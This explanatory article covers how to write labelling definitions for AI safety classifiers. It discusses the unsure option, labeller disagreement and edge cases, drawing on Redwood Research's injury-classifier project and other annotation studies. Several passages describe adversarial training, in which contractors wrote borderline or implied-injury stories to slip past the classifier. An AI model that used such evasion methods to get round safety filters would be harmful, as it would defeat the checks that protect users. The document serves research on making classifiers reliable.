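# Labelling definitions for safety judgements: edge cases, the unsure option and disagreement between labellers

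## What is a safety predicate, and why do people have to label it?

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no question about a text or an action, worded so that "yes" marks something to avoid. Examples are "Does this message threaten someone?" and "Does this sentence describe a new injury?" Developers of AI systems use such questions to build classifiers, which are models that score how likely the answer is to be yes for a given item. A company might run a classifier on every reply its chatbot drafts and withhold those that score too high.

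To build a classifier, developers need a large number of items with the answers already attached, plus a separate set, kept out of training, for counting the classifier's mistakes. The labellers who attach the answers are usually crowd workers or contractors, and seldom experts in the subject. They work from a labelling definition, a written rule with clarifications and worked examples that tells them when to answer yes. Developers then treat these answers as the truth, so if the labellers call a sentence injurious and the classifier passes it as harmless, that counts as the classifier's error.

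### Why a program cannot answer the question

Some predicates need no labellers. A few lines of code can check whether a text contains a given word. Code that looks for words on a list can't reliably check whether someone is injured in a sentence. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a classifier for injuries in fiction and found that "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if a word like "sword" also appeared and no food word like "bread" did. They used such rules to find passages worth labelling, but the rules could not settle whether anyone was hurt, since a sword can slice a rope and many injuries are described without injury words. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that ran the project, gave an example of the second problem in its first description of the work in 2021. A narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and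 the next sentence, "It had the effect that you'd expect", implies the injury without naming it.

Sometimes the evidence is several sentences back. In one passage that a contractor wrote to fool the classifier, John tells Sara he will text her something about the weather if he manages to wound a certain man. Hours later, Sara gets a text that forecasts snow. A reader has to remember the agreement to infer that the man was wounded.

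In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked Ziegler, the paper's lead author, why he had picked a task that only people could check. Ziegler replied that for many real problems nobody can write down a formal specification of what they want, and that research has to deal with this at some point. Somebody would also have to check any model that replaced the people. Ziegler said that if another model could tell whether a text still contained an injury, his team should simply have used that model as the classifier.

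Language models now do much of the labelling, but people often still label some of the data first. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful sentences in the written reasoning of AI models, eight people labelled a portion of the data to establish the correct answers. A language model then labelled all 56,931 sentences, using some of the human answers as examples.

Even a skilled reader also can't settle some cases from the story alone. Surge AI, a company that supplied labellers to the injury project, listed some of the questions its workers met, such as whether a slap on the arm is violent and whether a zombie is a living person. Somebody has to decide, and other people then have to apply the decision in the same way thousands of times.

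People cannot judge every output of a system in use. Ziegler and colleagues reckoned that a developer might pay labellers to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release. The classifier therefore imitates human judgement faster and at lower cost. Redwood Research described its classifier as a predictor of whether a human would say that someone got injured. If labellers share a mistake, a classifier that copies the mistake will pass its test.

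### The injury project

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system that could continue a story without introducing a new injury. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction (the prompt) and produced one more (the completion). A classifier scored the four sentences together, which the project called a snippet. If the score for a new injury was too high, the classifier rejected the completion and the system drew another, up to a limit of 100.

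The researchers used injury as a stand-in for failures of powerful future systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic. They wanted practice at driving a failure rate towards zero. They chose a mild, simple predicate so that a large team of non-experts could recognise failures, and so that a small model could do the task well enough for the team to push reliability to levels that machine learning research seldom studies.

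The project began in 2021 and its paper dates from 2022. Its classifier had 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny beside current models. The paper's account of the labelling is less dated, because a bigger classifier would not have solved the labelling problems. The paper gives the definition, the rules for settling disagreements, the counts and several mistakes.

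### From the predicate to the test

In rough order, developers choose the predicate, write the definition, recruit and train labellers, collect labels, combine them, audit them, train the classifier and test it.

The choice of predicate determines what the finished classifier can be good at. Ziegler told Filan that the project's notion of injury had turned out to be "kind of an expansive definition", which included a lot of ambiguous material. A predicate may cover far more than the harm its designers were worried about, so that effort goes into cases that worry nobody.

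Redwood's staff then wrote the definition as a short core rule, with clarifications and examples in a shared document. A written definition may not settle cases its writers did not foresee, and fan fiction contained many of these. The official rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so labellers asked about vampires and the Terminator. More recent projects try to address such cases early. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation on images with text, annotators first worked through a shared pilot set that covered the main sources of ambiguity, and the researchers used the results to refine the guidelines before the main labelling began.

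Redwood recruited labellers on the freelancing site Upwork, through Surge, and through a Facebook post. They had to correctly label ten snippets, known as gold items, whose answers Redwood's staff had fixed. Over 100 people took part, but 25 of them produced more than 95% of the labels. When so few people supply nearly all the labels, a habit that several of them share can become the standard for the whole dataset, and ten gold items are unlikely to expose it. Some later screening was more formal. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which needed labels across many kinds of harm, used a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who trained on the categories, did trial annotations and took a qualifying exam. *HarmThoughts* tested twelve candidates and set a fairly low pass mark, keeping the eight who scored above 60%.

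Labellers used a Redwood web page that showed the prompt and the completion, and chose "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" to say whether there was an injury in the completion. They did not know where a snippet had come from, which the researchers hoped would reduce bias. A miscommunication with the vendor removed "Unsure" from the test set.

When a snippet has several labels, someone has to combine them into one. In the training set, 89% of the snippets had only one labeller, so there was nothing to combine. Every snippet in the test set got two labels, and a third if the first two differed. A majority vote can give the wrong answer if two hasty readers miss an injury that the third noticed.

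In the audit, trusted people reread some of the labels. Redwood's staff checked a subset and corrected mistakes. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, the researchers reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations and sent work with a high error rate back for revision. An audit that looks only at disagreements misses items that both labellers got wrong.

Once the examples are labelled, a classifier is trained on them. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers picked passages likely to turn violent, which brought the injurious share of the initial training set to 10%, and then repeated the injurious snippets up to five times. The quality of the labels affects the quality of the model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new human labels for prompts from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and trained the same model on the old labels and on the new ones,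 with everything else held fixed. The new labels gave a better training signal. A classifier can also go wrong by learning some accidental feature of the labelled examples instead of the harm itself.

To test their four classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent stories. Ziegler told Filan that getting two labels for each snippet was already expensive, and a separate test set for each classifier would have needed four times as many labels. A good classifier is hard to test because it makes too few misses to learn much from. On this entire set, the best of the four missed two injuries and the worst missed three.

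### Counting the mistakes

The final classifier's test results show how developers express such errors. In this table, the rows give the labellers' answers and the columns give the classifier's. The paper reports the number of injurious snippets, the number missed and the percentage of harmless snippets flagged. The approximate counts are calculated from those figures.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
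|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled injurious | 2,445 | 2 | 2,447 |
| Labelled not injurious | about 23,900 | about 73,700 | 97,586 |
| Total | about 26,350 | about 73,700 | 100,033 |

Prevalence is the share of items for which the true answer is yes. Here it is 2,447 out of 100,033, or 2.4%. Prevalence depends as much on how the developers chose the items as on the predicate, which is why it was 10% in the initial training set.

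The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as harmless, which here is 2 out of 2,447, or about 0.08%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful, which is about 23,900 out of 97,586, or 24.5%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends directly on prevalence.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when prevalence is low. A classifier that passed everything would agree with the labellers on 97.6% of this test set but miss every injury. The real classifier was far better for this purpose, although it flagged so many harmless snippets that it agreed with the labellers on only about 76%.

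The researchers deliberately accepted the false positives, setting the threshold so low that the filter rejected any completion scoring above 0.18%. A classifier that flagged everything would never miss an injury, but it would also reject every harmless completion. To measure how much the filter reduced quality, the researchers asked contractors to compare filtered completions with unfiltered ones. The contractors preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Rejecting a harmless sentence matters little in a story, since the system can generate another. A medical chatbot's filter that rejected a quarter of harmless questions would be much harder to defend.

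The false negative rate also depends on very few labels. If the labellers had overlooked ten more injuries that the classifier also passed, one label in every 10,000 would be wrong, and the true number of misses would be twelve instead of two. Both recorded misses are also debatable. In one, a character says that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time she saw him; the researchers thought this probably implied injury or illness but noted that he might have been drunk. In the other, a mention of someone's past life implies that a person once died, which they called technically injurious. Under a slightly narrower reading of the definition, the final classifier would have no misses.

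The project failed by its own standard, even though these figures look excellent. It aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious completion. The researchers used adversarial training, in which contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed and the researchers added those examples to the training data. This doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure with a rewriting tool, from 13 minutes to 26, but did not measurably lower the failure rate on ordinary snippets, where the classifier had missed only two injuries before adversarial training.

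The classifier also still made blatant mistakes. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes working on a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that it "fell well short of that target" and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. It did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in its own training process could explain the results.

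One of those choices concerned borderline cases. Contractors were asked to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the text injurious, and they got no reward for making the injury unmistakable. So most of what they wrote was borderline, and whether it counted as injurious depended on the exact wording of the definition.

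## How do you write a definition of harm that non-experts can apply?

The core of the injury project's definition was two sentences long. A labeller answered yes if the completion introduced an injury to a person or animal, or showed that an injury from the prompt was more serious than it had seemed. Ziegler and colleagues added conditions on timing and severity, and counted illness and death as injuries.

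Without these conditions, labellers would have had to settle the same disputes themselves, and their answers would have differed. The quoted wording in this table comes from the paper, but the examples are illustrative and do not come from it.

| Wording | Dispute it settles | Counts as an injury | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "most natural interpretation of the text" | How far a reader may infer an injury | The bat hits his knee and he goes down screaming | She drinks her wine and falls asleep on the sofa |
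| "the completion introduces" | Whether an injury in the prompt is enough | After a man is shot in the prompt, the gunman shoots his brother | After the same prompt, a medic calls for a helicopter |
| "new", or "worse than you'd expect just from the prompt" | Whether more detail about a known injury counts | After a prompt about a sore elbow, a doctor finds that the arm is broken | After the same prompt, a doctor says the elbow will be fine |
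| "a living person or animal" | Who or what can be injured | A car breaks a dog's leg | A car knocks over a snowman |
| "started happening by the end of the completion" | Whether threats and narrow escapes count | Flames reach her hand and the skin begins to blister | He promises to break someone's jaw tomorrow |
| "a bruise or a cut" | How minor an injury can be | A slap leaves a purple mark | A friend taps him on the arm |
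| Illness and death count | Whether there has to be a wound | By morning the child has pneumonia | By morning the child is bored |

Asking labellers for the "most natural" reading rules out two extremes. If they had counted only injuries that the text names, the story generator could have freely implied injuries. If they had counted every injury that a reader could imagine, almost any sentence would have been a yes, because even the woman asleep on the sofa might have been poisoned. The standard still leaves a lot to the reader. One of the final classifier's two recorded misses was the remark that Logan "didn't look so good", and whether that counts as an injury depends entirely on what a reader finds natural.

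The answer for the other miss, the mention of a past life, depends on what "new" means. The mention counts as an injury if "new" means new to the reader, but a labeller who took it to mean recent in the story would answer no.

The rule about the completion exists because the filter could reject the generator's sentence but had no control over the prompt. Labellers still had to read the prompt to understand the completion and to judge whether an existing injury had turned out worse than expected. That comparison is probably the hardest part of applying the definition, because a nurse and a teenager may expect different outcomes when they read that a man is bleeding.

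The severity rule is easier to use because most people know what a bruise is and don't need a medical scale. It compares severity instead of listing injuries, so a concussion counts even if it leaves no mark. But the threshold is so low that a cut finger and a massacre get the same label, which helps to explain why Ziegler later called the notion of injury expansive.

Redwood's labelling page listed none of these conditions beside the question, which asked only whether there was an injury in the completion. Pneumonia isn't an injury in everyday English, so a labeller who had forgotten the definition could read the question correctly and still give the wrong answer.

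### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Redwood wanted its labellers to apply its rule, whatever they thought an injury was. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this the prescriptive approach. The people who build the dataset choose one view, write it into the guidelines, and ask labellers to set their own views aside. In the descriptive approach, the dataset builders instead ask labellers for their own views and treat the answers as a kind of survey.

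The right definition depends on what the labels are for. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow that policy. A researcher studying how people differ over what is hateful needs their honest opinions. According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), a loose definition may be better for such a survey, because a precise one would suppress the differences.

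To test how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions. The table gives each group's average agreement and its Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several labellers and corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

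| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between labellers. But people who got the short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The short definition said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. One likely reason it didn't help is that "abusive" needs defining almost as much as "hateful" does.

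The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, and by putting ten men and ten women in each group, which they expected to increase disagreement. Ordinary posts would probably produce higher agreement under all three sets of instructions. We also can't tell from the experiment which part of the detailed guidelines helped, because it didn't test their length, rules and any examples separately. The researchers told only the people with those guidelines to disregard their personal feelings about the posts, which may explain some of the difference. High agreement also doesn't mean that a rule is good, since people can apply a bad rule consistently.

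Still, the result suggests that a two-sentence definition may not be enough on its own. Redwood's core rule was about that short, but it covered a more concrete subject, and Redwood gave labellers further clarifications and examples. Nobody has tested how well the core rule works alone.

Röttger and colleagues list practical advantages of the prescriptive approach. Disagreement signals that a labeller has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the developers can fix either problem. The guidelines also put the chosen view in writing, so outsiders can object to it. With a descriptive dataset, it's much harder to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

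The prescriptive approach also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose which view labellers apply, and may overlook the people the harm affects most. Long guidelines take training and time to use. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. No guidelines can cover every case, so labellers will always fall back on their own judgement for some items.

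Many datasets unintentionally fall between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and abuse and found some that fitted neither. One gave labellers 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was that a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, and labellers had to decide for themselves what was problematic. Words like "inappropriate", "excessive" and "offensive" cause the same problem in a safety definition, because a criterion that uses them looks like a rule but depends on the labeller's opinion.

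### Splitting one judgement into several

One way to remove such words is to replace a broad question with several narrow ones. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a filter that handles requests containing images. In one case, a photograph shows a damaged lifting sling. The damage creates a risk if the user wants to lift something with the sling, but not if they want it for a lesson in which nothing will hang from it.

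The labellers separately assessed possible sources of danger, such as what the image showed, how it combined with the request, and what the user intended. For each source, they recorded whether it was relevant, whether the necessary evidence was available, and whether there was a risk. They could answer "uncertain" to any of these questions. They also chose an overall action: allow the request, warn the user, ask for more information or refuse. Two of the five labellers labelled each item independently.

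Cohen's kappa, the equivalent measure for two labellers, was 0.867 for relevance, 0.818 for evidence and 0.746 for risk. The labellers agreed most on whether a question applied and least on whether something was dangerous. The evidence and risk figures can be compared fairly because He et al. calculated both from the same 42,375 judgements, using only those where both labellers had already agreed that the source of danger was relevant. The relevance figure covers a different, larger set.

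Agreement on the action was 0.755, about the same as on risk. This doesn't show whether splitting the question improved agreement, because no group of labellers chose an action without answering the narrow questions first. The narrow questions did show where labellers disagreed. If labellers agree that a sling is frayed but disagree about whether it is dangerous, the guidelines need a better rule about danger, and the description of damage can stay as it is. When one answer for an item remained unresolved, the researchers could also still train on its other answers.

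But splitting a question can change the answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. The meal policy, for instance, prohibited high sugar content. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule.

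They then asked about each item in two ways. Twenty people who had not seen the rule answered a factual question about each of the three features, and the researchers counted it as a violation if a person ticked any of them. Another twenty people saw the rule and answered a normative question, whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals.

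Accumulated labelling errors could explain part of this gap. If a labeller wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless items will end up with at least one tick. Such errors are likely to accumulate in any definition that combines narrow questions with "or". But they can't explain the whole gap, because people who saw the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. For example, they were less likely to call the same dog large when that meant its owner had broken a rule.

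Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It remained when they told some people what the factual questions were for, such as judging whether meals were healthy. Whether people judged the violation before or after looking at the features also made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when answering yes amounts to an accusation, which may hurt someone if it is wrong.

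The gap also appeared in models. A model trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations and lost about as much accuracy as it would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. These tests treated the normative answers as correct, so the factual labels were likely to do worse. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people judge better by establishing the facts first. The rules were also invented, and nobody faced consequences.

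The choice between asking labellers about facts and asking them about a rule depends on what happens after they answer yes. Redwood's question about injuries was factual, and a yes only meant generating another sentence. If factual questions make labellers more likely to say yes, they suit a filter whose misses matter far more than its false alarms. A platform that suspends people for breaking its rules would do better to show labellers the rule and ask whether the post breaks it, since it will act on that answer.

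Developers can also ask labellers for both a judgement and the features that justify it. Balagopalan and colleagues did this with the people who saw the rule, who judged whether it was violated and then ticked the features that supported their judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes something similar, in which labellers record which guideline applies to each item. Most projects don't record this link, and the paper identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required it. Recording the guideline takes a few seconds per item. When two labellers disagree, developers can then see whether they relied on different rules or read the same rule differently.

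### What worked examples do, and how they mislead

Some parts of a definition are hard to put into words. You can write a rule that an injury must be at least as bad as a bruise, but labellers will learn where the line falls more quickly from examples of a slap that counts and a slap that doesn't. Examples also show how the parts of a rule fit together. A labeller who has seen that a medic calling for a helicopter is labelled "no" will probably understand that the injury has to be in the completion.

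People may copy features of the examples that have nothing to do with the rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Crowd workers had written the items, usually questions about a text, after reading instructions with a handful of examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one word pattern, and so did about 60% of the items the workers then wrote. For a task about how long events last, every example began with "how long", and so did most of the questions in the dataset.

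People sometimes use "how long" to ask about duration without being shown examples, but examples made the pattern much more common in a test by Parmar and colleagues. They asked ten graduate students in the field to write questions for two of the tasks, sometimes with examples and sometimes without. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. For the other task, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples, compared with 8% without. Ten people is a small sample, but the effect is large and fits what the 14 datasets show.

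These people were writing items, and Parmar and colleagues did not test whether examples also bias the yes-or-no answers that labellers give, though this seems plausible. If every positive example of an injury involves blood, a hurried labeller may start looking for blood and miss a poisoning. The finding about writing also matters directly for safety work, because safety projects often pay people to write harmful items, as Redwood did. If contractors see only a few sample tricks, they may write hundreds of variations on them and leave other weaknesses unexplored.

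Adding more examples may not be enough. In five of the 14 datasets, the workers used the dominant pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, and Parmar and colleagues note that these datasets had relatively many examples. They recommend varied examples, and suggest giving each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. This makes sense when the aim is variety, but it's riskier for yes-or-no labels under a prescriptive definition, where everyone should apply the same threshold, because two labellers who have seen different examples of slaps may end up with different ideas of what counts.

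A safer approach is to give every labeller the same examples but choose them so that superficial features don't predict the answer. For each example of an injury that mentions blood, the guidelines could include a harmless example that also mentions blood, such as a sentence about a blood donor's appointment card, and an example of an injury that doesn't mention it. Pairs that differ in a single fact are especially useful because the labeller can see which fact changed the answer.

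### A recent manual

Few projects publish the instructions they gave to labellers. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) included a translation of theirs in *DANGERLENS*. They had built a method that reads individual words out of a language model's internal calculations while the model refuses a dangerous request, and they wanted to know how many of these words named something harmful. A language model scored all the words, and two trained annotators scored a sample of 700 to check its scores.

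The annotators saw the request and one word, and scored the word from 1 to 3. A score of 1 meant the word was not harmful in itself, 2 meant it was related to harm but not specific, and 3 meant it expressed a concrete harmful concept, such as a weapon, a method or an insult. The manual's main rule was that annotators should assess the word itself and not treat it as harmful because of the request. For example, "how" and "step" aren't harmful words, even when the request is about making drugs.

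The manual then settled the easy cases in advance. It listed dozens of words that always scored 1, including "you", "please" and "answer". Punctuation and meaningless fragments such as "loquent" also scored 1, as did words about preventing harm, such as "refuse", "rescue" and "hotline". Protective words often appear near dangerous subjects, so without this last rule a tired annotator might mark them as harmful by association.

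Most of the remaining difficulty was in telling a 2 from a 3. Words that identify a possible victim, such as "child" or "elderly", scored 2. Words for a harmful tool, action or consequence, or for hiding what one has done, scored 3. Annotators who could not judge an item entered SKIP and gave a reason. The manual included instructions to read it in full before starting and to work independently, and a warning that the requests could be distressing.

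The two annotators agreed 94.0% of the time on the 100 words they both scored. Yang and colleagues calculated this figure using a tolerance rule they had fixed in advance, so it may count some close but non-identical scores as agreement. Because it comes from two trained people and a small sample, it is weak evidence of how a crowd would do with the same manual.

However, the manual's rules can conflict. Annotators are supposed to consider the word on its own, but also to give a 3 to words that a harmful answer would be likely to mention, which they can't judge without looking at the request. When a user asked for help with cheating on a calculus test, the language model gave the word "secret" a 3. An annotator who strictly followed the main rule would score it lower, because "secret" is an ordinary word on its own, while one who followed the rule about concealment could reasonably give it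 a 3. The manual doesn't give an order of priority for these rules, and a definition should do so whenever its rules can conflict.

### From "Is this reply harmful?" to a one-page definition

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives advice on cleaning and household repairs, and wants to label its replies. The company's first draft of the question is "Is this reply harmful?" Labellers could take this to cover insults, false statements, ruined carpets and electric shocks. The company is mainly worried that somebody will get hurt, so it narrows the question to "Does the reply tell someone to do something that could injure a person badly enough to need a doctor?" It then writes six rules.

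1. Judge the reply. Read the user's message to understand what the reply means, but don't answer yes just because the user asked for something dangerous.
2. The reply must recommend or encourage an action. Warnings, refusals and descriptions of accidents are a no.
3. Assume that the user does what the reply recommends and takes no safety step that the reply leaves out.
4. Ignore freak accidents. Someone could slip while mopping a floor, but advice to mop the floor is still a no.
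5. Count injuries and illnesses for which a sensible adult would see a doctor, such as a broken bone, a blistering burn or poisoning. Don't count upset feelings or damaged property.
6. Check the hazard list. If the reply recommends anything on it, answer yes even if rule 4 seems to point the other way. The list includes mixing bleach with ammonia, working on wiring without switching off the power, and burning charcoal indoors.

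The page ends with two clear examples and two near misses, which are items that look like one answer but get the other.

| Type | User's question | Reply | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | How to remove a stain from a toilet | Pour in bleach, add ammonia and scrub | Yes | It recommends something on the hazard list |
| Clear | How to remove a tea stain from a mug | Rub it with baking soda and rinse | No | Nobody who did this would need a doctor |
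| Near miss | Whether to mix bleach and ammonia for a tough stain | Never mix them, because the gas can damage your lungs | No | It warns against the action (rule 2) |
| Near miss | How to replace a ceiling light | Unscrew the old fitting, disconnect the wires and attach the new one | Yes | It never mentions switching off the power (rules 3 and 6) |

Labellers learn the most from the near misses. The reply about lungs is harmless despite containing the most alarming words on the page, and the ordinary-sounding instructions for the ceiling light could kill someone. A labeller who has studied both is less likely to judge a reply by looking for frightening words.

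The company has left many harms out of its question so that people can answer it. A reply that insults the user or reveals a neighbour's address now gets a "no", so if the company cares about these harms, it needs a separate question for each. Labellers will still disagree over rules 4 and 5, because people differ on what counts as a freak accident and on when to see a doctor. Before it pays for thousands of labels, the company should have several labellers try the page on a small batch of real replies, and revise the rules where the labellers disagree.

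The hazard list gives labellers knowledge that Redwood's labellers mostly didn't need. Anyone who can read a story can usually tell whether a character gets hurt, but many adults don't know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. The list covers only the dangers that the company has thought of. For other dangers, non-experts may all agree that a dangerous reply is fine because none of them knows the chemistry. If the chatbot starts answering questions about medicines, which have thousands of dangerous combinations, the company will need pharmacists to do the labelling.

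## How should edge cases be decided?

Labellers get stuck on edge cases for several reasons, and a rule that resolves one difficulty may not resolve another. For example, a stricter definition of "bruise" won't help a labeller decide whether a zombie is alive. This table sorts edge cases by cause. The shove and the zombie come from the injury project, and the other examples are illustrative.

| Cause | Example | Remedy | A rule that would settle it |
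|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threshold | One character gives another a hard shove | A cut-off | Count it only if it would leave a bruise or a cut |
| Unclear membership | A knight stabs a zombie | A list | Zombies, skeletons and robots are not living people |
| Missing context | A reply recommends "the usual dose" without naming the drug | A default | If the text leaves the danger open, answer no |
| Implied or past harm | A widow mentions her husband's fatal fall ten years ago | A reading rule | Count any harm that a reader would naturally infer, whenever it happened |
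| Harm in the request but not in the reply | A user asks how to poison a dog, and the chatbot refuses | A rule of scope | Judge only what the reply adds |

Surge AI's *AI Alignment Research*, an account of the injury project, asks whether a hard shove counts as violent. Redwood's cut-off depends on what the shove did rather than how hard it was. A shove into a stone wall would probably leave a bruise, and a shove onto a sofa probably wouldn't. When the story doesn't describe the result, labellers still have to guess.

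Surge AI's team had what it called "a fervent debate" about zombies, and the answer for this project was that they didn't quite qualify. A cut-off for how serious a wound must be couldn't have settled this, because the dispute was about who counts as a victim. A list of creatures can settle it, but only for the creatures listed. Giving a reason for each entry helps labellers decide about others. If the guide excludes zombies because they are already dead, a labeller can work out the answer for ghosts, though robots will still need their own entry.

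When context is missing, the default label should depend on which mistake is worse. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models recognise crises such as suicidal thoughts and domestic violence in Reddit posts. Its labellers, four mental health professionals, gave an ambiguous or incomplete post no crisis label unless it contained clear indicators. For example, they labelled a post about harm to a child as child abuse only if it gave enough information about the perpetrator's age or power over the child. Ziegler and colleagues instead broke ties between labellers in favour of the injury label.

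Both defaults make sense for their projects. A benchmark is easier to interpret if its positive examples are well evidenced, and a filter that must never pass an injury should treat doubtful cases as injuries. But the benchmark's default is a problem when developers use the benchmark to choose a model for real conversations, because a model loses marks for flagging an ambiguous post even if a good counsellor would have asked the writer a follow-up question.

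Byun and colleagues also had a strict rule that only the poster's own experiences counted. "My friend was choked by her husband" did not get a label, and neither did general remarks about self-harm. The rule prevents annotators from treating every mention of a crisis as a crisis. It also excludes the friend, who may be in serious danger, so a service that advises worried relatives would need a different rule.

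When the items are chatbot replies, labellers need to read the user's request even if a scope rule limits what they judge. Suppose a user describes a plan to poison a dog and asks whether it would work. The reply "Yes, it should" contains no harmful word, and a labeller who hadn't read the request would label it safe.

The two projects also had nearly opposite rules for interpreting text. Redwood asked labellers for the most natural interpretation, which includes things the text only implies. Byun and colleagues' annotators relied on explicit information in the post and avoided assumptions. If "It had the effect that you'd expect" follows a gunshot, it counts as describing an injury under Redwood's rule but probably not under Byun and colleagues' rule.

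A labelling guide should say how to treat past harm. Byun and colleagues had annotators mark each crisis as ongoing or past, choosing "ongoing" if both applied. In the test set, 209 of the 484 crisis labels, or 43%, were for past events. If the guide had asked only whether a post described a crisis, annotators would have had to decide for themselves whether these past events counted. The tag also lets developers include or drop past events later without paying for new labels.

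### How a guide grows from cases

Nobody can list all the edge cases before seeing the data, so developers write most good guides by settling disagreements between labellers. They run a small pilot, collect the items on which labellers disagree, decide how to label them, add those decisions to the guide, and relabel the earlier items that the new rules affect.

Suppose the company with the household chatbot asks two labellers to label 200 replies, and they disagree on twelve, five of which are about ladders. One labeller treats a fall as a freak accident, which the definition excludes, and the other thinks a broken leg is a predictable result of cleaning gutters alone. The company decides that advice to climb above the ground floor should be labelled yes unless the reply tells the user to have someone hold the ladder. It adds this rule to the guide, with one of the five replies as the example.

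The company then has to search all the labelled replies for ladders, roofs and gutters, and relabel those too, including the ones on which labellers agreed, because they agreed under the old rule. If it skips this step, its classifier will learn from early labels that mark ladders as fine and later ones that mark them as not fine. Storing the version of the guide with each label makes the affected replies much easier to find.

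Byun and colleagues revised their guide over three rounds. In each round, two experts independently labelled 60 posts, and the team reviewed their disagreements. The team added child abuse to the categories after the first round. In the third, it added the timing tags and separated active suicidal thoughts, which involve intent, a method or preparation, from a passive wish to die. The disagreements and expert discussions had changed what the researchers wanted to measure, so the revisions did more than clarify existing rules.

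Byun and colleagues report that consistency was higher by the third round, but their figures are mixed. The average overlap between the two experts' labels was 0.76, then 0.74, then 0.76, where 1 means they gave a post exactly the same labels. The number of possible labels rose from six to fifteen over the same period, which made the task harder, so a steady score may represent progress. Between the first two rounds, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.86 for sexual harassment but fell from 0.76 to 0.52 for domestic violence. Each round had 60 posts, so a few disagreements can change these numbers a lot.

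After the third round, only one expert labelled each post. This saved a lot of expert time, but disagreements between labellers could no longer reveal new kinds of edge case. A senior psychologist reviewed ambiguous cases at the end, which would catch some of these.

Even a single labeller may change the rule they apply as they work. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this change in a person's idea of a category "concept evolution". For example, someone sorting spam may start by labelling all newsletters as spam, then change their mind after seeing a useful one. Amershi (2016) reported in a set of slides that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave the same answer 81.7% of the time, so they changed their labels on about 37 pages.

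For six of the nine experts, a statistical test found that labels changed more often in one direction, such as from no to yes, than in the other. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, so this suggests that these experts had changed their idea of the category. Screening out careless workers would not have fixed that.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, in which people sort items into groups within the usual categories and tag the groups. A labeller might make a group called "shoves" inside the "no" pile. Slides from a University of Washington course describe two benefits: grouping makes the labeller's decisions visible, and moving, merging or splitting groups helps them revise those decisions. If the labeller later decides that shoves count, they can move the whole group instead of finding each item. Across five experiments, including a controlled lab study, Kulesza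 and colleagues found that people whose concept was changing labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling.

People can apply a poor concept consistently. The people using structured labelling were also working out their own idea of a category, while Redwood's labellers had to apply someone else's. Structured labelling therefore seems best suited to the staff who write the guide. They could group the disputed items from a pilot and make one ruling for each group.

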